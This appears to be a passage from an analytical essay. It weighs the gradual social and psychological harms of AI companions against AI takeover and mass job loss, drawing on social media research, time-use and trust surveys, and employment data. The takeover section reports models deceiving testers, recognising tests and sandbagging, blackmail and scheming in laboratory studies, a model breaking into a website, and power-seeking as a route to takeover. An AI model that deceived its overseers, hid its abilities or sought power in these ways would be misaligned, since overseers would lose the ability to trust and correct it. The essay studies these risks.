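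Reduced contact can also affect people who don't use AI. Suppose two friends meet whenever both are available, and AI makes each person who uses it 10% less available. If only one friend uses AI, they meet 10% less often, and the other loses that company without having changed. If both use it, they meet 19% less often (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The effect is larger for bigger groups. A card game that needs four particular people takes place 34% less often if all four use AI (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

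Experiments on individuals would miss much of this loss. If one of the two friends gives up AI and the other doesn't, their meetings recover from 81% to 90% of the original number, slightly less than half the loss. In the card game, one player giving up AI recovers only about a fifth of the loss. So a trial like Zhao and colleagues', in which participants' friends presumably kept using AI, could understate the effect on a whole society by a factor of two to five.

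The real fall would probably be smaller than 19%, because the example assumes that the friends are unavailable at random and make no effort to compensate. A woman whose friend is busy can ring someone else, and people rarely skip a fixed Thursday dinner to talk to a chatbot. If both friends use their chatbots late at night, when they would never have met anyway, they lose no time together.

Social media also creates what Haidt and Rausch call a collective action trap. In a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most other students on their campus were giving it up too, they were willing to pay to join in. AI companions are less of a trap, because someone who deletes one doesn't lose touch with friends.

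Effects on children could last much longer than effects on adults. Haidt and Rausch argue that puberty is a sensitive period, and cite a study in which the link between hours of social media and poor mental health was strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. The study found a correlation, and it doesn't show that any damage lasts. If damage did last for life, it would spread through the adult population slowly, because adult life lasts about sixty years and each year's school leavers replace roughly one adult in sixty. Twenty years after AI companions became universal in childhood, only about a third of adults would have grown up with them. Surveys of adults might show very little for the first decade, and by then several more year groups of children would have been exposed.

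A popular AI model can also push many people in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people ask their friends whether to leave their partners, and all of them follow the advice. The friends are wrong in 20% of cases, but they wrongly recommend staying as often as leaving, so the number of break-ups is the same as if everyone had received good advice. Now suppose they ask a chatbot that is wrong in only 10% of cases, but always in favour of leaving. The chatbot is wrong half as often as the friends, yet it causes 1,000 extra break-ups. Li and colleagues worry that institutions relying on similar AI recommendations could likewise reinforce the same bias across many decisions. On the other hand, a shared fault is easier to fix than the separate mistakes of thousands of friends, because the developer can correct it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update.

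### What can shrink them

People often adapt to a new technology. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. According to *The Loneliness Divide* (SmarterArticles, 2026), their 2002 follow-up of the same households found that most of the effect had disappeared.

The 2002 paper also included a larger sample, in which greater internet use seemed to help people who were outgoing or had plenty of support and harm those who were introverted or had little. In September 2026, Zhang Qiyang and colleagues made a similar argument about AI companions in *Nature Human Behaviour*, based on existing evidence rather than a new trial. They expect people with strong ties to use a companion as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation, and isolated people to use it as a substitute and gradually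 lose their social skills. But the studies from Guangzhou and Japan suggested that lonely people may gain the most.

Opposite effects on different people cancel out in a national average. That makes a general slide into isolation less likely, but it doesn't help the people who are harmed. If 80% of a country's people became slightly better connected and 20% became much lonelier, the average could stay the same while a large group no longer trusted anyone.

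Products change too. When Facebook spread through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, it had no news feed, so a study of its effects then may be a poor guide to its effects now. Chatbots are changing faster. GPT-4o handled delusions worse than the model before it, and GPT-5.4 handled them much better.

Laws and social norms can also limit the harm. In December 2025 Australia raised the age limit for ten social media platforms from 13 to 16, and Denmark, France and Spain are planning similar rules. An age limit weakens the trap that Bursztyn's students described, because a teenager's friends leave at the same time. But Australia raised its limit about 13 years after constant social media use began among teenagers, which Haidt and Rausch date to about 2012. Legislators in California and China have acted much sooner on AI companions.

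### The dispute over social media

Social media is the best available test of how effects on individuals become effects on a society, because billions of people have used it for more than a decade. Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often confuse: whether social media is safe for an individual teenager, and whether it helped cause the rise in teenage depression, anxiety and self-harm that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s.

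They answer the safety question with a firm no. One study they cite, of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, found that those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. They also cite other researchers' pooled analysis of 32 experiments on cutting down on social media, which found that depression improved by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28.

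Haidt and Rausch then connect the number of people harmed to the national trend. About 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media. If a tenth of them use it compulsively, that is almost four million people. Including those harmed by sexual harassment, blackmail, bullying and lost sleep likely brings the total to over ten million a year. Haidt and Rausch admit that this doesn't prove social media caused the trend, but they think it makes that "plausible and likely".

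The psychologist Candice Odgers disagrees. In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, she writes that hundreds of researchers have looked for large effects and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She argues that studies that follow people over time suggest that teenagers with existing problems use social media more or differently, and she cites an analysis of 72 countries that found no consistent link between wellbeing and the spread of social media. Odgers accepts that teenagers are struggling. According to UC Irvine, she points out that suicide risk has climbed since the 2008 recession, but she thinks the causes lie elsewhere. She also supports considerable reform of the platforms.

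Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies Odgers cites for reverse causation don't support it. One didn't measure time on social media, another found that distress didn't predict later use, and the third found that it did only in girls, and also found evidence for the opposite direction. They acknowledge a study, published as they were finishing, in which social media use didn't predict later symptoms in boys or girls.

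They also claim that studies with disappointing results often "blend" things that researchers should keep apart. For example, a review of 27 experiments by Chris Ferguson found an average benefit of 0.088, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When other researchers split the same experiments by length, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse and longer breaks helped by about 0.16. The split makes sense because people may miss an app for the first few days. But someone who divides up enough studies after seeing the results will usually find a favourable subgroup. The blog Replication Index complains that Haidt does this instead of engaging with his critics' arguments.

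In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026), Lloyd-Hurwitz and Andrew Przybylski, another critic, compared how three prominent American reports summarised the research on social media and teenagers' mental health. The reports were all published within 18 months, but shared less than 1% of their sources. The Surgeon General's office recommended limiting children's access, while the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the evidence didn't support causal claims about the whole population. A government asking whether AI is eroding social life could easily get equally contradictory advice.

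International differences suggest that social media use does not fully explain the decline in young people's wellbeing. According to Helliwell and colleagues, teenagers use social media in similar ways around the world, but young people's wellbeing has fallen both absolutely and relative to adults' only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand taken together. They conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, but not all of it. For girls in Britain and Ireland, a strong sense of belonging at school made about four times as much difference to life satisfaction as low social media use. The Happier Lives Institute (2026) notes that heavier social media use in the United States explains only a little of the country's wellbeing gap with Britain.

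### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiments took place before the 2020 American presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many outcomes they tested.

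These effects are much smaller than the ones Haidt and Rausch report from trials that were mostly small. Small trials that find little or no effect often go unpublished, which may explain part of the difference. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues report that the average psychological treatment improves people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, and that young Americans' emotional state, on a different measure, worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022.

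People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore couldn't show what would happen if people spent that time with others instead, and it took place during a pandemic, when there were fewer chances to do so. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, describes an earlier trial, before the 2018 elections, in which people who left Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends, knew less about the news and became less politically polarised. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), reports that the 2020 trials had little or no effect on political views or hostility to the other party. Results from one platform in one year may therefore not hold for another platform or year.

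Both trials removed individuals from a network that their friends still used, and the researchers acknowledge that the effects could differ if many people left together. To explain the whole decline of 0.37, leaving Facebook along with everyone else would have to help a person about six times as much as leaving alone. In the example of the two friends, that multiplier is about two, and it reaches six only for activities that need five people.

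Facebook's arrival at American colleges provides a rough check, because many students at each college joined around the same time. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* puts the harm to students at 0.09 standard deviations, one and a half times the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020. The two studies measured different things, and Facebook had changed a great deal in between. Still, this is the closest available measurement of the effect of a whole community adopting a platform, and it doesn't suggest a multiplier of six.

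On these figures, social media would not count as a civilisation-scale harm even if Haidt is right about the trend. A decline of 0.37 among the young is a serious harm to millions of people, but it is well within what Bostrom calls endurable, and it hasn't happened in most of the world. To do much worse, AI companions would have to affect people more strongly than social media has, or in more countries. Their effect might be stronger because a companion can replace another person, whereas social media mostly connects people to one another, however badly.

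### A long record of alarm

In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared these children to alcoholics. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) uses this case to show how closely past fears resemble present ones, though many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio plays. Eighteenth-century critics worried about "reading mania", and some ancient Greek philosophers worried about writing.

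Orben describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory of how technologies affect people. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and the alarm starts again. Orben compares the scientists to Sisyphus in Greek myth, whose boulder rolled back down the hill each time he got it to the top.

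Given this record of people predicting ruin from novels, radio and television, a similar prediction about chatbots carries little weight without evidence. But the record doesn't show that the next technology is safe, or even that the earlier ones were harmless. Nobody ran a trial in which whole towns gave up radio, for example. The record also leaves out alarms that proved justified, such as those over tobacco and leaded petrol, because nobody now calls them panics.

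Orben still takes possible harm seriously despite the cycle. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias warn in a 2025 *Science* paper that companies release products, including AI, faster than scientists can study them, and then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to act. They want governments to start testing remedies while evidence of harm is still coming in, and to require less evidence before acting when a company obstructs research. Haidt and Rausch give a possible example. According to court documents they cite, an experiment by Facebook's owner, Meta, found in 2020 that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and the company then called off further work.

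AI researchers disagree about whether worry about chatbots is another panic over new technology. In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues asked 13 researchers at a 2025 workshop whether emotional reliance on AI was fundamentally different from earlier dependence on technology, and slightly more than half thought it was not. The others pointed out that a chatbot adapts to its user and seems to return their feelings. One said, "The AI can argue for you to keep using it."

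### Trajectory neglect

Whereas panics involve too much attention to slow harms, Li and colleagues argued in October 2026 that AI safety work gives them too little. They call this "trajectory neglect", meaning that people concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single answers and identifiable incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. They write that such harms may be "less visible without being less significant".

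Part of the difficulty is measurement. A tester can check in seconds whether a chatbot explains how to make a poison, but to check whether it narrows people's outlook over a year, researchers have to decide what counts as narrowing, what to compare it with and how long to wait. Some groups may also be doing badly even when the average looks fine. Li and colleagues particularly object to inferring that a system is safe for years of use because a sample of its answers contained nothing unacceptable.

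They don't equate slow harms with existential threats, and they acknowledge that a change in a user isn't necessarily harmful, since good advice also changes people. They use the example of social media to work out what to measure, not as proof that chatbots will have the same effects. They also warn that monitoring people's conversations for gradual harm could become a form of surveillance.

With those caveats, the thesis is hard to dispute but quite modest. It explains why researchers might overlook a large, slow harm, but gives no reason to think that one exists. Social media is an awkward example of neglect, since parents, teachers and legislators have worried about its slow effects for years. The thesis fits AI companies better. California's law and OpenAI's framework both steer safety testing towards sudden harms, so a company can follow its own rules carefully without learning how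 using its product for a year affects people.

### Trends in trust and time together

Because social erosion also affects people who don't use AI, researchers need to track it by asking the whole population the same questions year after year. They can measure contact with time diaries, and trust with a standard question about whether most people can be trusted. The ability to act together is harder to measure, but they could count volunteers or record how many households get help from a neighbour after a storm.

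The United States has long records of social contact and trust. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) asks people how they spent their day, and *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) and *Survey* (Shannon, 2026) report its figures for socialising. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in One Another* combines its own poll with an older survey. The Marquette Law School Poll has asked about trust since 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Badger Institute reports the poll's results for all adults.

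| Measure | Earlier figures | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day socialising, all ages | 45 about twenty years ago; 41 in 2015 | 35 in 2025 | Pandey; Shannon |
| Minutes a day socialising, ages 15 to 24 | 60 about twenty years ago | 35 in 2025 | Pandey |
| Adults who say most people can be trusted | 46% in 1972; 34% in 2018 | 34% in 2023–24 | Pew Research Center |
| The same, in a different poll | 55% in 2021 | 51% in 2025 | Badger Institute |
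| The same, among adults born in the 2000s | 23% in 2021 | 35% in 2026 | Marquette Law School Poll |

Time spent socialising has fallen by 22% in twenty years. In the example of the two friends, a fall that size would occur if each became only about 12% less available, so a modest change in habits could account for it. Chatbots can't have caused most of it, since hardly anyone used them for the first 17 of those years. The fall was somewhat faster in the second decade than in the first, but that decade also included the pandemic.

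Trust also began falling long before chatbots, and in Pew's figures it has been level since 2018. The Marquette pollsters point out that each new generation has been less trusting than the one before, which makes social media an unconvincing main explanation as well. Among the youngest adults, who might be expected to show the effects of AI first, trust has risen by 12 percentage points since 2021. Everyone in this group was 21 or younger in 2021, and people may become more trusting as they settle into adult life, so the rise isn't evidence that chatbots help.

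Helliwell and colleagues report that in surveys in 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024, trust in other people and the frequency of social meetings declined most among women born since about 1980 and among the youngest adults. Most of that period came before chatbots.

The decline in contact that people fear from AI was already under way, so AI's share of it is hard to identify. If AI made every American 10% less available, the average time spent socialising might fall by another 19%, from 35 minutes a day to about 28. The time-use survey would easily detect a fall that large, but it couldn't show the cause. To find the cause, researchers would need to compare places that took up AI companions early with similar places that took them up late, as they did when Facebook spread across colleges. They would have to start soon, while some places have still hardly used AI companions.

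## Slow harm, AI takeover and mass job loss compared

Time and money spent on one danger from AI can't be spent on another, so the case for acting on gradual social and psychological harm depends partly on how it compares with other dangers. In an AI takeover, AI systems would seize control of the world from people. In mass job loss, AI would do so much work that a large share of people who wanted jobs couldn't find them. Job loss is a useful comparison because it would also build up over years, but it would be easier to track because governments already count jobs every month.

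### The argument for a takeover

The usual argument that AI might take over starts from how companies train it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and that power helps with almost all of them. A model may therefore learn to seek power, either as a habit or because it works out each time that power would be useful. If it were far more capable than people, it might take control and stop anyone from taking it back. Kasirzadeh adds that nothing naturally limits this process in the way that a shortage of prey limits the number of predators, because each computer an AI seizes makes it better at seizing the next.

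Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. AI systems have no bodies, but they could control existing machines, and many people already work for others they have never met.

He is less sure that AI would choose to. In his view, people who call a takeover inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He does take a weaker version of the argument seriously. Models behave strangely for many reasons, and some of that behaviour may be both persistent and destructive. For example,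 a model might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. Amodei calls this a real risk but puts no number on it. (He also runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in the risk being manageable.)

AI models have already shown some of the behaviour that a takeover would require. Amodei's examples include deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that, in a few studies, models recognised that they were being tested and misled the testers about their abilities or training objectives. Most of this evidence came from laboratories, but in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

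Breaking into a website is much less extreme than trying to rule the world. A model might do it because it is pursuing an ordinary task recklessly, which is dangerous but doesn't require the model to seek lasting power. OpenAI also found out about the break-in. But if models can recognise tests, their good behaviour in tests is only weakly reassuring.

Forecasts differ widely. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. The survey predates ChatGPT by years, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. Duvenaud's estimate of 70% to 80% covers more than a takeover. There seems to be no comparable survey on the chance that loneliness, flattery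 or lost skills will cause an existential catastrophe.

### What the employment figures show

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%, which is far from mass job loss. Unemployment can fall while jobs are being cut because the two figures come from different surveys, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that revisions also removed 78,000 jobs from the figures for September and October. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

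AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) summarises the latest results from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who track employment using records from the payroll company ADP. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was about 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Employers seem mostly to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed the ones they had. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

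Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply, months before ChatGPT appeared. A hiring slowdown also shows up quickly in such a narrow age group, because about a quarter of its members turn 26 each year and only new recruits can replace them. But a slowdown that began in 2022 doesn't easily explain why the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

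Studies of unemployment are also mixed. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because people there take longer to find new jobs. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes about half of the overall decline in job-finding since mid-2023 to workers less exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even when it included people who wanted a job but weren't counted in the usual figures. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment (reported in EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

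These findings are compatible because the 19% gap compares occupations. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes a nurse instead, the gap widens without anyone becoming unemployed.

Some forecasts are much gloomier than the data. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026) models an American labour market in which AI triples productivity but cuts employment by 23%, with half of the loss in the first five years. If the country has about 160 million jobs, that means losing roughly 300,000 a month for five years, about fifty times November's loss. The model also allows an outcome in which AI keeps improving without limit and employment rises. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. When machines replaced farm workers, people moved to factories and later to offices, but he expects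 AI to be good at many of the new jobs that displaced workers might move to.

### Lost wages and lost influence

Governments could make up for lost wages if people still had the political power to insist on it. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, about 60% of American output has gone to labour for over a century. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and pays 60 in wages. If AI then took over every job and doubled output to 200, a 30% tax on output would replace all the lost wages. People might miss their work and colleagues, but nobody would have to be poor.

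The harder problem is making sure the payments continue. Workers can strike, and governments need their taxes. Amodei argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. If the government cut the payments from 60 units to 20, people without jobs couldn't strike. They could vote, but the owners of AI companies might have far more money to spend on politics. Amodei worries that this is already starting. He estimates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output at the time, and notes that Elon Musk's fortune of about $700 billion is a larger share.

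Pensioners are an encouraging example, since many countries pay them generous pensions even though they neither work nor strike. But those countries still need the taxes and cooperation of younger people who expect to retire one day, so we can't infer from pensions how a state would behave if it needed nobody's work.

Wages tend to recover after a recession because employers need people again. If machines kept doing the work more cheaply, people might never regain the influence that came from being needed. Mass unemployment alone could therefore be a global catastrophe, but it would probably have to bring a lasting loss of political influence to become an existential one.

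### The scenarios side by side

The table compares a severe version of each scenario. For gradual social harm, that means a world in which AI has replaced much of people's contact with one another and weakened their judgement. The severity and scope ratings use the terms of Bostrom's grid, and all entries are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Gradual social harm | AI takeover | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
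| Severity | Endurable for most, crushing for some | Crushing, possibly extinction | Endurable if governments share the wealth |
| Scope | Global but uneven | Global, including future generations | Global, probably starting with office work |
| Permanence | Probably temporary | Probably permanent | Temporary for wages, possibly permanent for influence |
| Strength of evidence | Good for small effects, weak for catastrophe | Real misbehaviour, but no attempt at lasting control | Good data, but no mass job loss so far |
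| Speed | Decades | Possibly days, after longer preparation | Years to decades |
| Ease of detection | Low | Low beforehand | High for jobs, low for influence |
| Chance of correction | Good if people notice and want change | Fair beforehand, almost none afterwards | Good while voters keep their power |

Most people can endure loneliness, though it drives some to suicide. An AI takeover could kill everyone, or it might leave people comfortable but with no say in their future. Mass job loss would be disastrous wherever governments left people without an income.

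Social harm would be uneven because some isolated people seem to benefit from AI companions. Job loss might take much longer to reach the world's subsistence farmers. A takeover would affect everyone, including generations born after it.

Social harm is probably temporary because children are born without dependence on chatbots, and some adults regained contact with others within two weeks of giving up AI. An AI powerful enough to take over, by contrast, could presumably defend its position.

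The evidence doesn't clearly favour any of the three. Researchers have measured small effects on loneliness and a possible effect on young people's jobs, and they have seen models deceive testers and break into a website. In each case, the claim that these could lead to catastrophe rests mostly on argument.

Social harm would take decades to spread through a population, as one generation replaces another. Amodei forecasts that office jobs will be lost much faster, though he expects some companies to take years to adopt AI. A takeover could be very quick because computers run faster than people can respond.

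Job loss is easier to track than social withdrawal. The US Labor Department published November's job figures on December 4, but nobody publishes a monthly count of people who have stopped seeing their friends. Lost political influence would also be hard to detect, because elections could continue as usual. Amodei warns that the kind of dangerous behaviour that could lead to an AI takeover might develop in training but not appear in tests.

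These harms are easiest to correct while people can still act. Companies can redesign a chatbot, and governments can set age limits or tax AI profits. Developers can retrain or shut down a dangerous model, but only if they discover the danger before the model takes control.

### Comparing expected losses

Expected loss is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing the whole future and a 50% chance of losing 2% of it both have an expected loss of 1% of the future. A 2% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, but on this measure a 50% chance of it would deserve as much concern as a 1% chance of losing everything.

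Losing 2% of the future is much worse than making life 2% worse for a while. If humanity has a million good years ahead, a permanent 2% loss is equivalent to losing 20,000 of those years, while a century in which life is 2% worse is equivalent to losing two. The table gives the expected losses, assuming that either harm would begin now.

| Period counted | 1% chance of losing everything | 50% chance that life is 2% worse |
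|---|---|---|
| The next century only | 1 year | 1 year |
| A million years, if the 2% loss lasts a century | 10,000 years | 1 year |
| A million years, if the 2% loss is permanent | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |

Someone who cares only about the next century would rate the two dangers equally, whether or not the 2% loss ended after that. For someone who gives the far future full weight, the takeover is 10,000 times worse if the 2% loss eventually ends, and no worse if it is permanent. If the 2% loss had a 1% chance of being permanent, the expected loss would be about 100 years, a hundredth of the expected loss from a takeover. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely the 2% loss is to be permanent, which no study of chatbots has measured.

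Even a correct estimate of expected loss wouldn't settle where to spend money. Suppose a programme could cut the chance of a permanent 2% loss from 50% to 40%. That would save 0.2% of the future. If the same money could only cut the chance of a takeover from 1% to 0.9%, it would save half as much. (All these probabilities are invented.)

### How one danger could increase another

People who lose their jobs often lose colleagues, a routine and the money to go out, and an AI companion is a cheap way to fill the time. Folk and Dunn found that isolated people tended to use chatbots more four months later, which fits this, although they weren't studying unemployment. Young people who can't find work would also miss out on the friends they might have made in a first job. But unemployment also gives people time, which some would spend with family and neighbours, especially if many of their friends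 were out of work too.

Dependence and distrust could make a takeover harder to resist. People would have to notice the danger, agree about it and switch off systems they relied on. Some users have already fought to stop OpenAI retiring GPT-4o. If a government said it had to shut down a popular AI companion in an emergency, a distrustful public might assume it was lying. An AI that sought power could also exploit its users' trust. Amodei counts influence, as well as military force, among the ways AI could gain control.

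None of this would make much difference if the AI were too capable for anyone to stop. The people best placed to prevent a takeover are probably a small number of engineers and officials. Their success may not depend on whether the public is lonely, but it does depend on their own judgement. Engineers who leave most of the checking to AI could miss a warning sign, just as the shop owner missed the bad clause in her contract.

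Even a small increase in the risk of a takeover could be important. If weaker resistance raised the chance of a takeover from 1% to 1.2%, the expected loss would grow by 0.2% of the future's value. A permanent 2% loss would need a 10% chance to match that increase. Gradual social harm might therefore do more damage by making a takeover easier than by making life worse directly.

Job loss could also make a takeover easier, because companies would have fewer employees who might notice something wrong or refuse an order. Amodei warns that societies may have to face the other dangers amid public anger, and perhaps unrest, over unemployment and concentrated wealth. But that anger could help if it led voters to demand tighter control of AI.

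### The dispute over priorities

Kasirzadeh calls for "equal attention" to how social risks could build up into existential ones. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, like that for nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share signs of trouble. She argues that people who study only sudden takeovers will miss dangers that grow gradually. That justifies some attention to gradual harm, but equal attention needs a stronger argument, such as evidence that extra research would reduce the danger about as much in either field. Li and colleagues ask only for "sustained attention".

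One objection is that calling gradual harms existential dilutes the word, which is useful because it singles out disasters that leave no second chance. If it also covered ordinary loneliness, officials might take it less seriously, and a company could claim to have reduced existential risk by adding a break reminder to its app. This objection applies to Eisikovits, who uses "existential" more loosely, but mostly not to Kasirzadeh, who keeps the usual standard and describes another way such a disaster could happen.

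Other critics think existential risk already gets too much attention. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether existential warnings distract the public from the immediate harms of AI. Across three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or no headlines. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. These headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people thought were more likely than existential ones.

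In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the one hint of distraction. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and a larger experiment three weeks later didn't reproduce it. The experiments also measured only opinions. Even if people worry about both dangers, money spent on one can't be spent on the other, so existential risk might still draw funding and researchers away from present harms.

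Amodei gives gradual social harm much less prominence than Kasirzadeh does. His essay has separate sections on takeover and economic disruption, but puts unhealthy changes to human life under "indirect effects", in a final section he calls "a catchall for unknown unknowns". There he asks whether most people could become addicted to AI, or "puppeted" by a system that watches them constantly and tells them what to do and say. Such a life might seem good but lack freedom and pride in achievement. He hopes that once people have trustworthy AI, it will help them anticipate and prevent these problems.

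Addressing takeover first makes sense if a takeover would end any chance of solving the other problems. But emotional dependence is already a known risk, since OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of heightened attachment. Children are also forming habits now, and they will be adults by the time a later solution arrives.

Some work would help with both slow harm and AI takeover. Amodei wants models to have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. If developers could train a model to be candid with users about their quarrels and with developers about its own behaviour, they would reduce both sycophancy and the risk of a takeover. Other work on the two dangers needs different people, since a psychologist who studies schoolchildren over ten years probably couldn't have spent that time securing data centres.
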